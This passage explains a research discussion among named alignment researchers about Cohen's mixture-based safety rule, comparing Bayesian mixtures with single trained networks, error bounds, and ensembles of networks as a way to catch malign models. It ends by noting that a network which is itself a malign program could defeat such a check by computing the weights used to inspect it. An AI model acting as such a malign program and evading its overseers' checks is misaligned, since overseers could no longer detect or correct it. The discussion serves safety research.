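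The two levels of inference are easy to confuse, as the same discussion shows. Evan Hubinger first objected that Cohen had assumed the trained network to be a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah pointed out that the Bayesian updating represented the process that selects models. Hubinger agreed, but thought that most of the danger came from the ways gradient descent is not Bayesian.

Hubinger and Christiano both compared training to a search for the single most probable model, which leaves no set of policies to consult. Relying on a single model also weakens the guarantee on errors. According to Cohen, a mixture's error bound grows with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the truth, while the bound for the single most probable model grows with 1/w. If the prior weight is one in a thousand, the mixture's bound is about 10 bits of excess loss, and the single model's is about a thousand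 mistakes. Vanessa Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and comparing them. Hubinger expected networks from the same training process to behave very similarly, so they might all be malign together.

If researchers could read each hypothesis's weight and prediction from the activations, an internal mixture might supply the missing set of policies, and they could apply Cohen's rule inside a single network. This might catch a malign writer among the network's hypotheses about its context. It would not protect against a network that is itself the malign program, because that program would compute the weights.
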